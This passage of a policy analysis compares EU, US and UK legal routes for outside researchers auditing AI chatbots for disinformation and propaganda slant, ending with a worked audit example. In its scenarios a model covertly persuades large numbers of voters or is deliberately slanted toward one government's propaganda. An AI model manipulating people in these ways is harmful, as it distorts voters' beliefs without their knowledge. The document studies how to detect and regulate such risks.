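Signatories to the code must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or powerful decision-makers. The code focuses especially on back-and-forth conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect.

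Much of what disinformation auditors measure doesn't fit this definition well.

| Case | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot takes a wrong registration deadline from an old web page | No | Nobody meant to mislead anyone |
| A chatbot repeats a false story that a government planted online | Probably not | Weaker models do this too |
| Someone uses a model to write thousands of fake news articles | Possibly | The purpose is strategic, but older and cheaper models can also do it |
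| A model persuades large numbers of voters who don't know its purpose | Yes | It closely matches the code's description |

A company might still have to consider the first three cases. When signatories look for other systemic risks, they must draw on a longer list of examples that includes "false content" and risks to democratic processes. The code also treats a model's tendency to produce misinformation as a possible source of risk. But the company decides whether any of the three cases is a systemic risk, and it can argue that an ordinary false answer isn't specific to the most advanced models.

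The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) called for the risk list to name concrete threats to elections, including disinformation campaigns and fake messages that discourage people from voting. This would make it harder for a company to describe manipulation only in general terms. It wouldn't settle which threats are specific to advanced models, since someone could also use a crude voice clone to tell people that their polling station has closed.

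A signatory can narrow the subject further, as Google has done. Google DeepMind (2026) tests its models for harmful manipulation and has set an experimental warning level for it. That level concerns direct conversations in which an AI changes people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. It fits the persuasion experiments described earlier, but it would probably not cover an operation that uses a model to write articles for fake news sites.

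The interpretation may still change. In a taskforce, companies that signed the code have discussed scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Disinformation auditors could usefully propose a scenario too, such as a hidden campaign that uses a model to talk with voters in whichever of their country's languages has been tested least.

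### Proposals for a research right

Outside researchers have none of these powers. The Commission decides whether to evaluate a model, and the company decides which evaluators to admit under the code. Anyone can report a suspected breach through the complaint tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but the tool covers AI systems rather than models and doesn't give the complainant any access.

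In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues proposed amending the AI Act to give outside auditors access to data and models, at least for "high-risk" systems. That category includes AI used in hiring and systems designed to influence votes, but generally excludes ordinary chatbots. For disinformation audits, the right of access would also have to cover general-purpose models.

The simplest version would copy the DSA's procedure for vetted researchers. A team would apply to the AI Office, which would check the team's independence and security. An approved team could then ask the current model and the previous one a set number of questions. This access would fill the largest gap in the DSA's procedure.

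Companies would have three main objections.

At five cents each, the 12,000 answers needed to detect a two-point rise in propaganda citations would cost $600. Keeping old models running would cost much more, because they need chips and engineers that the company would rather use elsewhere. The law could limit access to models retired in the past year and let the company load them only when a team has approval.

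Answers to test questions reveal little that a paying customer couldn't learn. Training data and system instructions are more sensitive, but the EU already lets independent experts see source code if they promise to keep it confidential, and the same terms could apply to researchers. The objection about secrecy gets stronger as more teams are approved, since each one could leak.

Giving auditors a model's weights creates a security risk, because anyone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how outsiders could look inside a model safely. Most disinformation audits wouldn't need the weights. Giving auditors a version without safeguards is a more realistic worry, because a team approved to study propaganda could also ask it for help with a biological weapon. The provider could remove only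 the safeguards against political deception.

The security objection is therefore strong against sharing model weights but fairly weak against a limited right to ask questions. A company could also object that the Commission can already evaluate models, so a research right would duplicate its work. This objection would be more convincing if the AI Office had enough staff to examine every serious suspicion. Independent teams could also check the office's conclusions.

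### The United States

American frontier AI laws mostly require companies to disclose how they manage extreme risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, publish a report with each new advanced model and report critical incidents to the state. They must disclose how much they used third-party evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

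The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Propaganda doesn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and was due to apply from January 2027.

California came closer to compulsory audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to commission yearly audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

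US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports proposed penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The board would be a government body, closer to the AI Office than to a right for researchers.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill senators first proposed in 2021, comes closest to the DSA's research access. It would require large platforms to share data with approved researchers. But it defines a platform as a service where users mainly see what other users post, so it wouldn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

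The First Amendment protects free speech, which limits what such laws can require. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as disinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to let researchers run a test seems easier to defend, because the company doesn't have to express a view. A duty to reduce "disinformation" would be much harder to defend.

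The First Amendment gives some protection even to foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it. A law that forbade chatbots to repeat a foreign government's claims would face a similar challenge. Courts haven't settled how far a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. The First Amendment also makes it hard for the government to punish auditors, such as a university team, for publishing their results.

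### The United Kingdom

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give independent researchers information for research into online safety. Until ministers make those regulations, researchers can't demand information under the Act.

The power applies only to services that the Online Safety Act 2023 regulates, which include some chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that the 2023 Act covers AI tools that search more than one website or database, and services where users can share AI-generated content with each other. The Act should therefore cover ChatGPT's web search, but it may not cover a chatbot that answers only from its training and doesn't let users share anything. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the 2023 Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, though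 that wouldn't necessarily bring them all within the researcher-access power.

The Online Safety Act doesn't cover most lawful disinformation aimed at adults, but it does cover content that amounts to the crime of foreign interference, which could include a covert campaign by a hostile state. A research project on state propaganda would therefore fit the power better than one on ordinary wrong answers about elections.

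In July 2025 Ofcom set out options for improving researchers' access, including new legal duties for companies and an independent intermediary to manage the data. An intermediary would suit chatbot conversations, because researchers could study them without either the company or the university keeping a copy.

The UK also has the AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the persuasion experiments described earlier. It has more technical expertise than most regulators and has tested many leading models before release. But it can't force companies to hand over their models, so it relies on their cooperation.

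### One suspicion in three places

Suppose a university team suspects that a company's new model favours one government's propaganda. The team writes 600 questions based on that government's false stories and asks the company's old and new models, with web search off. The old model repeats the false story in 96 answers (16%) and the new one in 144 (24%). If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 3.5 to 12.5 percentage points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

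The team also tests false stories from three other governments. If those results barely change, the new model hasn't become more likely to repeat false stories in general. Because search was off, the cause is probably in the model or its instructions. The team still can't tell whether someone slanted the model on purpose or its training data happened to contain more of that government's material.

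| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal data for the team | Yes, if the service is designated and the regulator approves | No general right | Only under regulations made by ministers |
| A public body that could look inside the model | The AI Office, by law | Only if the company agrees | The AI Security Institute, if the company agrees |
| Main legal obstacle | Showing a systemic risk | Free speech | Showing that the research concerns online safety |

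In the EU, the team could send its results to the AI Office and the scientific panel. If the office opened an evaluation, it could examine the training data and run both models without the company watching. The team wouldn't need to prove first that the slant was deliberate, because the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a suspected systemic risk. But if the slant was accidental, the company could argue that it wasn't "strategic" and so wasn't harmful manipulation. If the model powers a designated service such as ChatGPT, the team could separately apply under the DSA for the company's own test results.

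An American team could publish the same findings with strong legal protection against government interference, but it would have to rely on publicity or the company's goodwill to learn the cause. A British team could take the findings to the AI Security Institute or, if the propaganda looked like foreign interference, to Ofcom. Either team could also try the European routes, since vetted researchers under the DSA can work anywhere.

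The team would need much less help if the company let people download the model. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which offers its models for download. The center found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models in the comparison. A university could run a similar test on its own computers and publish every question and answer, which would help readers who distrust an American agency's verdict on a Chinese competitor. The university would probably still need the training data to find out how the slant got there.
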